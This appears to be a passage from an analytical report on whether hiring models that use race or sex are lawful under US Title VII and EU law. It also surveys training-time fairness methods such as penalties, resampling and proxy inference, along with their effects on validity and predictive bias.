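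In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact liability from its credit regulation. The change would make it harder for women to challenge a sex-blind model that overestimated their risk, and lenders still could not correct the model by adding sex as a predictor.

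## What employment law allows

Employers have much less freedom to use group membership than federal prisons, which score men and women with separate models, or American lenders, which may score applicants partly by age. US law plainly forbids different cutoffs for different races or sexes in hiring tests. It very probably also forbids a model that takes race or sex as an input, and probably forbids separate models, although some legal scholars disagree. Employers have more freedom to use group membership while building a model if the finished model doesn't use it. No court appears to have ruled on a hiring model that takes race or sex into account, so lawyers must reason from cases about pensions, written exams and college admissions.

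### Disparate treatment

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, forbids employers with at least 15 workers to reject any individual because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained the usual test of causation. If changing only the person's sex would change the employer's decision, sex was a cause, even if other things also mattered.

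A group-aware model that affects who gets hired seems to fail this test. In the earlier example where the blind model underpredicted group B, the group-aware model set a passing score of 0.82 for A and 0.42 for B. About 13% of A's members score between those two numbers, and the employer would have hired each of them if they had belonged to B. The legal test compares how the same model would treat an applicant in each group, so many more people have a complaint than the roughly 2% of A's members who lose a job they would have got under the blind model.

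Statistical accuracy is not a defense to a claim of disparate treatment under Title VII. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer made women pay almost 15% more into its pension fund than men on the same salary, because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court found disparate treatment even though nobody disputed the statistics, because Title VII protects individuals and many women do not outlive the average man. A separate mortality table for each sex is a simple case of separate models, which makes *Manhart* the closest Supreme Court precedent. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* accepted accuracy as a justification, but that case concerned due process in sentencing.

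Title VII does not allow business necessity as a defense to intentional discrimination, as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) points out. Proving that a race-aware model has higher validity would therefore not make it lawful. A narrow exception lets an employer require a particular sex, religion or national origin when the job demands it, but it never covers race.

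Affirmative action is another possible justification. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, describes the leading case, *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). A company reserved at least half the places in a training program for Black workers, who held 1.83% of its skilled craft jobs but made up 39% of the local labor force. The Supreme Court upheld the plan because it was temporary, served the law's purpose of ending segregation and did not completely shut out white workers. A group-aware model fits these conditions badly because it has no natural end date and reduces a minority group's chances when the blind model overpredicts that group's performance.

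### Disparate impact

Disparate-impact liability goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were illegal regardless of the company's intent.

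Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991. Under it, the person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove the business-necessity defense described earlier. If the employer does, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

This rule applies to group-aware models as well as blind ones. If the blind model overpredicts B's performance, adding group membership as a predictor increases the adverse impact against B. That would give B's members evidence for a disparate-impact claim in addition to their disparate-treatment claim.

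The Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the federal rules that contain the four-fifths threshold, address aggregation bias fairly directly by covering cases where members of a group do better or worse on the job than their test scores indicate. In such cases, the employer may replace the test, or keep it and revise how it uses the scores so that people's chances of selection match their chances of success on the job. Group-aware scoring would be a natural way to do that, but Congress has since restricted how employers may revise scores.

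### The 1991 ban on adjusting scores

Under section 703(l) of Title VII, employers selecting people for jobs or promotions may not "adjust the scores of" employment-related tests, use different cutoffs, or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress passed the section when it ended the race-based scoring of the General Aptitude Test Battery. The section makes no exception for adjustments that improve accuracy.

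Group-specific cutoffs clearly violate it. Whether a group input does is less certain, because an employer could argue that it never adjusted a score and that the model produced only one. But a group input adds the same number of points to the prediction of every member of B, and separate lines add an amount that depends on the test score. If the test existed before the model, a court could easily see both as adjustments to the test's results.

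The argument is stronger for a model that reads whole résumés or interviews, because there may be no earlier score to adjust. A court would also have to decide whether such a model is an "employment related test", a term the statute does not define. The general ban on disparate treatment would still apply even if section 703(l) did not.

In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), an appeals court held that a fitness test can lawfully set different standards for men and women if those standards demand the same level of fitness from both, given their physical differences. The FBI test in that case required 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female trainees. An employer might argue that a sex-aware model likewise demands the same predicted performance from everyone. But the court relied on physiology, so its argument seems hard to extend to race or to a test of reasoning ability.

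Section 703(l) covers only selection for jobs and promotions. It would not apply to a model that predicts which employees may quit so that the employer can offer them mentoring, one of the other uses that Hickman and colleagues suggest. The ban on disparate treatment would still apply if using the model gave women and men unequal benefits.

### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court considered what an employer may do after it discovers adverse impact. New Haven gave firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates, giving adverse impact ratios of 0.54 and 0.34. All ten candidates who scored high enough for immediate promotion were white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and firefighters who had done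 well sued.

The Court ruled for the firefighters. It held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact. The unequal pass rates were not enough, because the exams were job-related and the city had no strong evidence of an equally valid alternative that it had refused to use.

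The Court also reasoned that if section 703(l) bars an employer from rescoring a test by race, the employer may not take the larger step of discarding the test for the same reason. The opinion also discusses banding, which treats scores within a certain range as ties. The range would have been the same for candidates of every race, but the Court wrote that the city would still have broken section 703(l) if it had adopted banding after seeing the results to make minority candidates' scores look higher. A uniform rule can therefore be illegal if an employer chooses it to change the racial outcome of a test that people have already taken.

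The Court was more permissive about test design. It said that, before administering a test, employers may consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Kim notes that the Court also seemed to approve of how New Haven had prepared the exams. The city had oversampled minority firefighters when designing the written test and put minority assessors on every oral panel.

Lawyers disagree about how broadly *Ricci* applies. Kim reads it as protecting the firefighters who had studied and paid for a particular exam. On this reading, future applicants have no such stake in an employer's current procedure, so the employer can change it for reasons of racial fairness. The Office of Legal Counsel reads the case as an example of a broader principle that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. For a hiring model, the question is whether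 an employer may rebuild it before the next round of applications because the last round showed adverse impact.

### *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*

In 2023, the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court based its decision on the Constitution's equal protection clause and on Title VI, which covers organizations that receive federal money. The decision indicates how the current Court might approach race in a hiring model, although it does not interpret Title VII.

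Several of the Court's objections would apply to group-aware models. The Court said that race may not count against an applicant or work as a stereotype, but a group indicator adds or subtracts the same number of points for every member of a racial group, based on the group's average. The Court also called categories such as "Asian" too broad, and an employer needs such categories to fit the model. It criticized the universities for setting no clear end point for their use of race, and an employer would keep using race as long as it improved predictions.

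The universities, however, defended their use of race by citing the benefits of a diverse student body. They didn't argue that race made their predictions more accurate, which is the main argument for group-aware models, so the Court did not have to address that argument. It is still unlikely to succeed under Title VII after *Manhart*.

White and male applicants can also now sue more easily in some parts of the country. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected the extra burden that several appeals courts had placed on plaintiffs from majority groups.

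### The four designs compared

The table shows how these rules would apply to a private employer that uses race in hiring. The entries are inferences from the statute and the cases, since courts have not ruled on such models.

| Use of race | Disparate treatment | Section 703(l) | *Ricci* | Reasoning of *Students for Fair Admissions* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group input | Very probably unlawful | Probably a score adjustment | Avoiding adverse impact is a weak excuse | Against |
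| Separate models | Probably unlawful, but disputed | Arguably a score adjustment | Avoiding adverse impact is a weak excuse | Against |
| Group-specific cutoffs | Unlawful | Expressly forbidden | Avoiding adverse impact is a weak excuse | Against |
| Training-time use only | Unsettled | Risky if it changes existing results | Favorable before testing, unfavorable after | Unclear |

Title VII treats sex nearly the same way, apart from the narrow exceptions above. Government employers must also obey the equal protection clause. Courts judge a government's use of race under "strict scrutiny", which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored method. They judge its use of sex somewhat less strictly.

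### Can separate models be lawful?

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman offers the best-known defense of separate models. She argues that an algorithm with separate prediction tracks may use race only to decide which other information is relevant to a person. In the earlier example, one test predicted performance only in group A and the other only in group B. On Hellman's view, an employer could use group membership to choose the right test for each applicant without assuming that either group performs better.

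As Kim explains, Hellman thinks courts should apply strict scrutiny to generalizations about a racial group, but not to generalizations that merely refer to race. When the police look for a suspect whom a witness described as white, they use race without assuming anything about white people in general.

This defense works better for models with different slopes, which are closer to what Hellman has in mind, than for models with a group indicator. A group indicator is a generalization about a group. Separate regressions normally estimate a different intercept for each group as well as different slopes, and a different intercept has the same effect as a group indicator. The claim that a test predicts poorly for Black applicants is also a generalization about them, and it may be false for the person whose score the employer discounts.

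Hickman and colleagues reject Hellman's conclusion, and they are probably right about employment, since two applicants with identical answers would get different scores only because of their race. An employer could try to avoid this by giving everyone both tests and weighting them equally, but in the example that would make the predictions much less accurate.

Kim thinks the first question about a race-aware algorithm should be whether its particular use of race is discrimination at all, since only discrimination needs a justification. Other scholars start by asking whether affirmative action law can justify the algorithm. Kim relies partly on *Duffy v. Wolle*, in which a man lost a promotion after the employer advertised the job nationally to attract a more diverse pool. The court held that having to compete with a larger number of qualified people is not a legal injury.

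By the same reasoning, she argues, a developer may collect more data on an underrepresented group, oversample it, or drop a biased predictor, such as supervisors' ratings that mark down equally productive Black employees. White applicants have no right to a model that uses those ratings. She also considers it lawful to choose a different outcome to predict, as when a hospital predicts patients' health instead of their medical costs. But selecting a fixed percentage from each racial group, or transforming scores by race to equalize selection rates, probably breaks the law.

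Kim's main argument about causation is that no single correct model exists. Developers make many choices, and several models can be equally accurate while ranking individuals differently. A rejected applicant therefore can't assume that the employer would have used one particular model if it had ignored race. This argument is strong when race is used only in training, but weaker when race is an input, because anyone with access to the model can change the applicant's recorded race and see whether the score changes. Kim nonetheless sees good arguments that some uses of race at scoring time are lawful. She wrote before *Students for Fair Admissions* and says there was no case law on the exact point at the time.

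Xiang (2021), in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, is more worried about the conflict between law and computer science. Most techniques for reducing bias need data on protected attributes, while the law favors decisions that ignore them. Courts could therefore allow biased algorithms but forbid correcting them. Her example is a rule the US housing department proposed in 2019, which would have protected housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they used no protected attributes or close substitutes for them. A pooled model with severe aggregation bias could have qualified for this protection. The department dropped the provision from the final rule in 2020.

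Xiang also reports that fear of liability discourages companies from measuring bias. Developers rarely have the demographic data they would need to measure it, except in fields where the law requires such data. An employer without this data can't find out whether its model misfits a group, so it can't look for a lawful correction.

She proposes using causal inference, which tries to separate what causes an outcome from what only accompanies it. Courts would let a developer use a protected attribute to cancel an effect of race in the data, but not to increase it. This fits the statute's phrase "because of", but it requires a lot of evidence. To know which use of race was allowed, an employer would first have to know whether a gap in supervisors' ratings came from bias, and the ratings alone can't show that.

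### The employer's bind

In the earlier example, a blind model underpredicted group B, and adding group membership as a predictor raised the adverse impact ratio from far below the four-fifths threshold to above it. An employer that uses the blind model may be liable for its adverse impact, but adding group membership, the most direct way to reduce that impact, is probably illegal.

The bind is often less serious for the employer than for the applicants. The blind model in this example has a validity of 0.494, which is high for a hiring test, so the employer has a good chance of proving it job-related. Rejected members of B would then have to identify an alternative that is equally effective and has less adverse impact. They could hardly cite the group-aware model, since an employer can't be liable for refusing to break the law. The employer would probably win, and the applicants whose performance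 the blind model underpredicted would have no remedy.

An employer faces more legal risk if its model works badly for one group. When a test hardly predicts performance in group B, the employer may struggle to show that rejecting members of B for low scores is job-related. It could look for another test that predicts well in both groups, which *Ricci* allows before the next round of hiring.

The law makes employers give up both validity and equal selection rates only when using group membership as a predictor would reduce adverse impact. Most studies of cognitive tests have found that a common regression line overpredicts the performance of Black workers. In those cases, a model that used race would reject more Black applicants, and the ban on using race protects them from it. Hickman and colleagues' account, in which employers lose on both counts, fits cases of underprediction much better.

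### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has tried to end disparate-impact enforcement without changing the statute. In April 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, 2026). The order's objection, according to a Justice Department press release, is that disparate-impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. The department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) then dropped the disparate-impact theory (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026).

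In its opinion of June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel went further and reinterpreted the statute, concluding that disparate-impact liability is constitutional only as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination. On this reading, aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related, and an employer only has to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. The person suing must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and identify an alternative that works equally well. The opinion does not address age discrimination, which comes under a different statute.

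If courts adopted this view, an employer with a pooled model would rarely be liable, so the bind would mostly disappear. But employers would have less reason to look for aggregation bias. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to the burden of the Uniform Guidelines, which list 34 essential items of documentation for a study that compares test scores with job performance. Psychologists also use such studies to find out whether one regression line fits every group.

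The opinion increases the legal risk of using protected attributes during training. An employer might choose a model's weights so that it selects more Black applicants, even though the model never receives an applicant's race. Under the principle that the Office of Legal Counsel draws from *Ricci*, this could be intentional discrimination against the applicants who are rejected as a result. The office supports the principle with *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court case about voting districts, and with Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to review a school's admissions policy. A voting case and a dissent are weak support for a rule about private employers. The principle also seems not to cover an employer that uses group data only to make its predictions more accurate, because that employer isn't trying to change the racial balance.

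The EEOC has since withdrawn its guidelines on affirmative action, which had encouraged employers to adopt race-conscious plans in response to adverse impact. The withdrawal appeared on July 6, 2026, according to the National Law Review. The Office of Legal Counsel had called those guidelines unlawful and questioned whether *Weber* is still good law, but only the Supreme Court can overrule it.

Rescinding the Uniform Guidelines has taken longer. The EEOC planned to publish a final rule in November 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review notes that the EEOC's rule would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines.

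Some of those agencies have acted on their own. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its rules on federal hiring. Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* reports that the Labor Department rescinded its rules on affirmative action by federal contractors, including its own copy of the guidelines, effective October 26, 2026.

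The government's position on demographic records is less consistent. On June 24, two weeks after the Justice Department called the guidelines unconstitutional, another federal office approved their record-keeping requirements until June 2029. DirectEmployers (2026) therefore advises federal contractors to keep asking applicants for their race and sex. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the separate workforce reports that large employers have filed since 1966. According to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026), the commission approved the proposal by two votes to one, and the reports typically cover more than 50 million employees at about 73,000 employers. These reports count people by job category, so they can't show whether a model fits a group poorly, which requires applicants' scores linked to their group and later performance.

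### What the federal changes leave in place

The Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII or end disparate-impact claims by private individuals or under state law (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). Courts do not have to follow the opinion, and lawyers disagree about which agencies do. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) calls it binding on all federal agencies, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC.

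Private lawsuits therefore remain a risk for employers and their suppliers. In May 2025, a federal court in California let older applicants pursue a nationwide collective claim that Workday's screening software discriminated by age. State and local rules also apply. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the audits must report selection ratios by sex and race. That requirement would remain even if the federal four-fifths rule changed.

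Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders have called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers. An employer that stopped checking for adverse impact could still lose a private suit, and a later administration could revive federal enforcement. An employer that keeps checking and then changes its model may have to defend the change against applicants from the other group. Bloomberg Government describes this as a difficult choice for companies that test their hiring methods.

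### Europe

European Union law also distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. For race and sex, an employer can justify it only in narrow cases, such as a genuine requirement of the job. Indirect discrimination means using a neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify it by showing that the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. EU law has no general equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

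A group input or a separate model is likely to be direct discrimination against anyone whose score it lowers because of race or sex. The closest ruling is *Test-Achats*, an insurance case that the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2011. EU law had let countries allow different premiums for men and women if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The court struck down this exception with effect from December 21, 2012, because it had no time limit and conflicted with the aim of equal treatment. Insurers can no longer base new customers' premiums on sex, even where men and women differ in their average claims.

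*Test-Achats* concerned insurance, not hiring, and its reasoning depended partly on the wording of one directive. But as in *Manhart*, the court rejected accurate statistics as a lasting justification for treating men and women differently. Age is an exception in Europe, as in American credit law. EU countries may let employers treat people differently by age if this is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim.

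The EU's rules on positive action, its term for affirmative action, are another obstacle to group-specific cutoffs. Sweden once required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex over a better-qualified candidate of the other sex, unless the difference in qualifications was too large. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court of Justice found this incompatible with EU law. Employers may sometimes prefer a woman over an equally qualified man if they assess both individually, but a lower passing score for one group goes well beyond breaking ties.

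Data protection law also limits the use of protected attributes in training. The General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion or health, with listed exceptions. Sex and age are not among the specially protected categories, so a European employer can check a model for aggregation bias by sex much more easily than by ethnic origin.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds an exception that allows developers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring tools, to process specially protected data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Developers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the protected data, keep them from being passed to others, and delete them once the bias is corrected. Amendments that began as a European Commission proposal in November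 2025 extend the exception to other AI systems and to organizations that use systems built by someone else.

The exception concerns data protection and does not override the ban on direct discrimination. An employer may use applicants' ethnic origin to find out that a model fits one group poorly, but it still has to correct the model without scoring people differently because of their origin.

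## Using group data only in training: what the substitutes recover

The law allows employers some use of group membership while they build a model, provided the finished model never receives it. Computer scientists and psychologists have developed several methods for this that can greatly reduce adverse impact but rarely do what a group-aware model does. Most raise the scores of people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not the original model underpredicted that group, so they can make aggregation bias worse.

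### Penalties and predictor removal in video interviews

Ordinary regression chooses the weights that give the smallest squared error. An employer can add a cost for differences between the groups' average predictions, so that training minimizes

Σ_i (y_i − ŷ_i)² + α Σ_j w_j² + β Σ_k (m_k − m)².

The first term is the prediction error. The second keeps the weights, w_j, small so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns. In the third, m_k is the average prediction for group k and m is the average for everyone. As β grows, the model relies less on predictors that separate the groups. The employer needs group membership only to calculate the averages, and the finished model applies the same weights to everyone.

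Rottman, Gardner and colleagues tested this penalty on recorded video interviews in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (2023). All five researchers worked for HireVue, which sells interviewing software. Their data came from 32,989 people who applied to teach at one American organization, which later rated the 13,518 it hired. The predictors were 768 features from a language model and 15,517 indicators, each recording whether an applicant had used a particular word. Software guessed each applicant's sex, race and age from names and video stills. The researchers trained the models on 70% of the applicants and tested them on the rest.

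They compared the penalty with the more familiar approach of removing predictors. For each predictor, they divided its contribution to the groups' score gap by its contribution to the predictions overall. They dropped the 100 predictors with the highest ratios, refitted the model and repeated this 40 times. In a linear model, a predictor's weight appears in both contributions and cancels out, so the ratio depends only on how much the groups differ on the predictor and which group it favors. A very useful predictor can therefore be dropped as early as a nearly useless one.

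The table gives the results for Black and white applicants. The adverse impact ratios are estimates that assume normally distributed scores and a cutoff that 20% of white applicants pass. Overprediction is the signed d_Mod described earlier. Both overprediction and the score gap are in standard deviations.

| Model | Validity | Score gap | Adverse impact ratio | Overprediction of Black applicants |
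|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.556 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.543 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Penalty, β = 3 | 0.501 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Penalty, β = 100 | 0.482 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 predictors removed | 0.509 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 4,000 predictors removed | 0.418 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

The penalty worked better than removing predictors. At its weakest setting in the table, it cut the score gap by a third, and the loss of validity was too small to distinguish from chance. Passing the four-fifths rule would have lowered validity by about 0.055, by the estimate above. The same penalty nearly eliminated the gaps by age and sex. An employer that cares about diversity might well accept this trade.

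But the penalty worsened the misfit between the model and the groups. The original model slightly overpredicted Black instructors' ratings, so a race-aware model would have lowered their predicted ratings. The penalty raised them instead, and overprediction tripled. Black instructors' ratings averaged 0.44 standard deviations below white instructors' ratings, so when the model predicts almost the same average for both groups, nearly all of that gap becomes prediction error.

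Rottman and colleagues reply that this may be desirable if the ratings are biased. A model trained on biased ratings can pick up signs of group membership that have nothing to do with performance. If managers underrate women, for instance, the phrase "my husband" may lower an applicant's score. The penalty partly corrects that bias, but it introduces an error if the difference in performance is real. The organization rated its instructors with a single question, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

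### Resampling the training data

An employer can also change the training records instead of the training objective. Suppose 60% of white applicants passed a screening, but 46 of 100 Black applicants did. Adding 35 copies of records from Black applicants who passed brings the Black pass rate to 81 of 135, which is also 60%. A model trained on the enlarged data is less likely to associate Black applicants' characteristics with failure.

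The second of three studies in Zhang and colleagues' article tested this on 2,501 applicants to a service company. The company had passed 60% of white, 46% of Black and 37% of Hispanic applicants. The researchers trained models to reproduce these decisions from interview transcripts, from 16 self-report scales, or from both. They added or removed Black and Hispanic applicants who had passed, so that those groups' pass rates in the training data ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 times the white rate. They trained 9,702 models and tested them on applicants left out of training. They did not resample the test data.

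Equalizing the pass rates in training had small effects. When the models used the self-report scales to select half of the applicants, it raised the average ratio of Black to white selection rates from 0.69 to 0.75 and lowered accuracy from 56.8% to 56.0%. Always guessing "fail" would have been right 50.6% of the time. To raise the ratio above 0.8, the researchers had to reverse the original disparity and give Black applicants a training pass rate 1.4 times the white one. For the interview models, equal pass rates raised the ratio only from 0.87 to 0.88.

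The most accurate model used both kinds of predictor. Equalizing pass rates in its training data lowered its accuracy from 70.6% to 69.3% and raised its adverse impact ratios from 0.72 to 0.75 for Black applicants and from 0.61 to 0.65 for Hispanic applicants. It still failed the four-fifths rule for both groups. Adding artificial applicants generated from the real ones worked about as well as adding copies of real applicants. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), a preprint of the study, reports the same modest averages.

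"Accuracy" here means agreement with the company's past decisions. If those decisions were unfair, a model that agrees with them less often is not necessarily worse, and a model that reproduced them perfectly could not reduce adverse impact. The study has no job performance data, so it can't show whether resampling changed validity.

The researchers also tried making the groups equally large. A pooled model fits the largest group best, so this addresses aggregation bias more directly, but it raised the ratios by only about 0.01. Even where equalizing the groups improves the fit for a small group, it shifts some of the misfit to the larger one, as in the invented example at the start.

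### Learning groups from other inputs

Only one of these approaches tries to reproduce what separate models do. In *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) let an algorithm form its own groups, using no data on protected attributes even during training. A small neural network uses a person's other characteristics to assign them to one of two or more groups, each with its own logistic regression. The network and the regressions are trained together to favor assignments under which each group's model predicts better for that group than the pooled model or any other group's model does, which are the conditions Ustun and colleagues proposed. A penalty keeps the network from putting nearly everyone in one group.

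The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of using two learned groups, two known groups or a pooled logistic regression. Each figure is an average over five random splits of the data. For each of the two rearrest datasets, the paper gives two figures for the learned groups, and the table shows the lower one.

| Predicted outcome (known groups) | People | Pooled | Known groups | Learned groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
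| Income (race) | 48,842 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| Rearrest (race) | 7,214 | 63.8 | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Violent rearrest (race) | 4,743 | 81.4 | 79.9 | 81.9 |
| Credit risk (sex) | 1,000 | 70.7 | 65.9 | 74.2 |
| Bank deposit (age) | 45,211 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 90.2 |

Separate models for known groups were less accurate than the pooled model on all five datasets, which is further evidence that they don't generally raise validity. Models for the learned groups were more accurate than both. In these data, race, sex and age seem to be poor indicators of where the relation between predictors and outcome changes.

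The comparison favors the method, though. A neural network that chooses between two regressions is much more flexible than a single regression, and Cai and colleagues did not test an equally flexible pooled model. Sorting people into two clusters by similarity and fitting a regression to each came within about 1.3 points of the learned groups on every dataset, and did better than them on violent rearrest. They also tuned their settings to maximize one of the measures they report.

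The method protects the groups it learns, which need not match any legally protected group. A model can satisfy the method's conditions and still predict badly for Black women if they are spread over both learned groups. The learned groups can partly match protected ones. In the rearrest data, one contained a much larger share of nonwhite men under 45, and the other a larger share of nonwhite women aged 25 to 45. The researchers prove that learned groups can do as well as known ones when the other inputs fully identify the protected attribute, but in that case, as explained earlier, a sufficiently flexible blind model would have little need for the attribute. The researchers did not report selection rates.

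### Guessing the group through proxies

If a model must equalize selection rates but can't use group membership as an input, training pushes it strongly toward features that correlate with membership. Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley raised this objection in 2018, using an invented hiring dataset in which the employer hires by work experience, and women on average have less experience and longer hair. An ordinary model ignores hair length, which doesn't help predict who gets hired. When the researchers required the model to hire men and women at similar rates, it favored applicants with long hair. As a result, some short-haired women lost jobs that the ordinary model would have given them, while some long-haired men gained jobs.

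The same pattern appeared in records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's program at an American university. Reviewers had approved men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the approved women to rejections. They then trained a model with a limit on the gap in approval rates between men and women. The limit helped men whose countries and academic interests were more typical of female applicants, and it hurt women who resembled the typical man.

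Lipton and his colleagues also proved that group-specific cutoffs are the most accurate way to keep the gap in selection rates below a given limit. These cutoffs leave the order of people within each group unchanged, and hair length doesn't affect who is selected. The researchers therefore preferred open use of group membership to methods that hide it.

Divol and Gaucher (2024) confirmed the main points in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, which studies the most accurate predictions that have the same distribution in two groups. If the model can use group membership, the best predictions preserve the order within each group. If it can't, the best predictions depend only on a person's expected outcome and an estimate of which group the person belongs to, and they may not preserve the order within a group. Divol and Gaucher also show that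 the best rule for accepting people without using group membership may reject an applicant under a lenient standard and accept the same applicant under a stricter one that admits fewer people.

Large neural networks also learn to infer a person's group. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognize traits such as smiling in photographs of celebrities, with a penalty when the rate of positive predictions differed between groups such as men and women. They then tested how well a simple classifier could recover the group from the network's last layer. A stronger penalty made the group easier to recover in 71 of 72 comparisons, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. In one case, the classifier identified a person's sex with 98% accuracy. Photographs reveal sex much more clearly than most job tests do, so the effect may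 be weaker in hiring.

Guessing group membership reduces accuracy more as the permitted gap in selection rates shrinks. In simulations from *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024), group-blind and group-aware classifiers were about equally accurate when a large gap was allowed. Under stricter limits, the group-blind classifiers' error rose sharply, while the group-aware classifiers' error stayed fairly stable.

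The usual reply is that American law forbids group-specific cutoffs, so employers can't use the better method and must choose between a blind model trained with a penalty and one trained without. Rottman and colleagues consider the penalty lawful because the finished model doesn't receive group membership. Lohaus and colleagues disagree. They built a network that openly estimates a person's sex and adjusts the score accordingly, and it made nearly the same decisions as a network trained with a penalty. They could also identify people whom the penalized network would have treated better had they appeared to be the other sex, which they argue is disparate treatment. No court appears to have decided the question.

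### The proof that penalties create predictive bias

Zhang and colleagues give the guess an exact form. In the first study of their article, they consider an employer that wants the best expected performance for a given adverse impact ratio, but can't use race when scoring. They prove that it should rank applicants by

E[Y|X = x] + λ · P(minority | X = x).

The first term is the best group-blind prediction. The second is a bonus that grows with the probability, given the other predictors, that the applicant belongs to the minority. The employer sets λ just high enough to reach the required ratio.

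The proof assumes a model flexible enough to represent this formula and a large training sample from the same population as the applicants. These assumptions favor the algorithm, so more data or a more powerful model would not remove the problem.

The bonus is larger on average for minority applicants unless the predictors carry no information about race. Suppose λ is high enough to equalize the two groups' average scores, but the minority group performs worse on average. Equal scores then correspond to unequal performance on average, so a common line overpredicts the minority group's performance. The researchers conclude that adjusting an algorithm to shrink group differences must create predictive bias, even when every predictor is unbiased.

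This approach can hurt high-scoring minority applicants. If minority applicants score lower on average, a high score makes it more likely that an applicant belongs to the majority, so the best-qualified minority applicants get the smallest bonus. In simulations with five common selection measures, such as a cognitive test and a structured interview, when the algorithm had to reach an adverse impact ratio of at least 0.7, it rejected more than 20% of the Black applicants whom an ordinary model would have selected. Validity fell from 0.48 to 0.37 as the required ratio rose from 0.3 to 0.7. About 90% of 4,320 simulation runs showed significant predictive bias. Such bias was also common in test records from a Fortune 500 company, where the groups' average performance differed by only 0.11 standard deviations.

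The earlier worked example shows how the bonus compares with a group-aware model. Group B makes up 20% of applicants, scores half a standard deviation lower than A on the test and performs 0.2 better than A at the same score. Suppose that résumés also mention a hobby, unrelated to performance, that 80% of B and 20% of A have. The employer hires the top 20% of all applicants. The penalized model in the table uses a λ of about 0.53, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule.

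| Model | Passing score, B with hobby | Passing score, B without hobby | Adverse impact ratio | Average performance of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, test only | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.683 |
| Blind, test and hobby | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.685 |
| Blind, test and hobby, with penalty | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.671 |
| Group-aware, one cutoff | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.690 |

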